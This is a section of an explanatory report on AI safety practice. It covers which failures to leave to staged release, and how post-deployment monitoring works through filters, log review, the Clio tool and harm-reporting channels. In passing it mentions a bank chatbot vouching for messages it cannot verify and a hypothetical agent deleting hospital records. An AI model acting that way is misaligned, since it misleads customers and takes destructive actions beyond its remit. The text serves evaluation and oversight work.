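### What to leave to staged release and monitoring

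Some failures are too rare or too dependent on real users for any practical test to find. A team can reasonably leave a failure to be found during staged release if each case does little damage, somebody will notice it quickly, and the company can reverse it. A chatbot that sometimes answers in the wrong language meets all three conditions, but an agent that might delete a hospital's records fails at least the first, because a single case could do serious harm.

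Rarity alone is not a good reason to wait for a staged release to reveal a failure. The bank's failure A is rare, but by the time a staged release had a 95% chance of showing it, about three customers would have lost money. The bank would do better to limit the damage in advance and monitor for a more common warning sign, such as the chatbot vouching for a message it can't verify.

Monitoring can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Clio, a tool that looks for "unknown unknowns" in how people use the chatbot Claude. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies combine several methods. Fast filters check messages as they arrive, slower software examines the suspicious ones, and periodic reviews of the logs look for patterns that both have missed. More sensitive filters catch more failures but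 also produce more false alarms for staff to check.

A product's own monitoring software can't detect every harm. A customer who followed bad loan advice may discover the mistake a year later, and the chatbot's logs will show only an ordinary conversation. Companies therefore need an easy way for people to report harm, including people who never used the product, such as the subject of a deepfake. CSET recommends that a human review complaints about AI-supported decisions, which would also help the person who complained.

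After release, the company knows how often people use the system and has a much better idea of how often it harms them. It can then replace the guesses in the priority rule with these figures and rerank the tests for the next version.
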